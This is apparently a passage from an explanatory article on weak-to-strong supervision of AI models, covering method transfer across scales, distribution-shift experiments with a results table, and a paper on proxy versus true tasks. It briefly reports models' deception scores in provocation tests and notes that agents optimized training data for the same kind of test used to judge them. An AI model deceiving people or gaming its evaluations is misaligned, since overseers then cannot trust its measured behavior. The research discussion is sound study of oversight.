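The broader benchmark score separated bad methods from good ones but did not identify the best. Chen and colleagues tested some methods in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. On deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The team tested only four methods for each of two kinds of behavior, so this pattern may not be general.

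Developers could also avoid transferring a method between scales by searching for one directly on the model they want to train. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the agents closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents had optimized for that same kind of test, and people or other models could still judge the behavior it measured. Neither would be true of a task that nobody could evaluate.

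### When the supervisor does not know the data

Most weak-to-strong experiments draw the supervisor's training examples and the examples it labels from the same dataset, but real supervisors may have to judge work unlike anything they have seen. For instance, a radiologist used to one type of scanner may misread images from another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* examines such cases.

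The researchers trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. They trained a stronger vision model on these labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds, this student did worse than its supervisor, even though it was still the more capable model. In the 2023 experiments, students almost always did better than their supervisors.

They then compared methods on images from unfamiliar camera locations, hospitals or time periods. The table shows the PGR for ordinary photographs and the average PGR for the three unfamiliar collections. I calculated only the first figure, using the published accuracies.

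| Method | Ordinary photographs | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | 61% | 1.8% |
| Confidence loss | 68% | 2.8% |
| Bootstrapping | 55% | 6.7% |
| RAVEN, with three supervisors | 66% | 16.1% |

Among the three older methods, the confidence loss was best on ordinary photographs and bootstrapping was worst, but bootstrapping was best on unfamiliar images. A developer who had chosen a method by its results on ordinary photographs would not have chosen the best one for unfamiliar images.

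RAVEN, the researchers' own method, learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors. It first trains the student only on examples where all the supervisors agree. The student usually gave the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, although it had no correct labels to identify that supervisor. But its average accuracy on the unfamiliar images was 51.5%, far below the ceiling of 81.2%.

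In text experiments on product reviews, students with seven or eight billion parameters were less accurate with the confidence loss than with plain training, by under 0.6 percentage points, whether or not the reviewers were familiar to the supervisor. EleutherAI had found a slight advantage for the confidence loss at a similar scale, so even the direction of a small effect can depend on the dataset.

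### Can anyone predict which methods will transfer?

In May 2026, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* described a general version of the problem. It distinguishes the true task, which people cannot reliably judge, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to supervise. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Good performance on the proxy is useful only if it carries over to the true task. Researchers can establish that only by understanding generalization well enough to predict it or by finding a way to evaluate the true task.

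The argument concerns training AI research agents, but it applies equally to choosing a weak-to-strong method. The proxy is a high PGR on questions with known answers, and the true task is to get good answers when nobody can check them. Anthropic hopes that a method that worked across many subjects could help train agents to evaluate research that has no clear measure of success. But researchers would first need a reason to believe the method also works on that kind of research.

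The existing experiments suggest that bootstrapping should help in other settings when a wide capability gap is the main obstacle, and that methods relying on the strong model's initial opinion should fail when that opinion is weak or inaccurate. Without correct labels, supervisors can check whether the opinion is weak but not whether it is accurate.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* treats changes between training and deployment as less of a problem, partly because developers can keep training a model on the data it meets in use. The image experiments suggest that this helps only if somebody can still supervise the new data well enough. The students in those experiments trained on the unfamiliar data, but their supervisors labeled it so poorly that plain training achieved almost nothing.

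The other route is to evaluate the true task. For this, the same paper proposes using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, and research projects that finished after a model's training data ended. Either could support a stricter test of weak-to-strong methods. One team would choose a method and all its settings for a new subject, using only information that real supervisors would have. Another team would hold the correct labels and score the result once. The score would then measure both how well the method works and how well people can choose a method without the answers.
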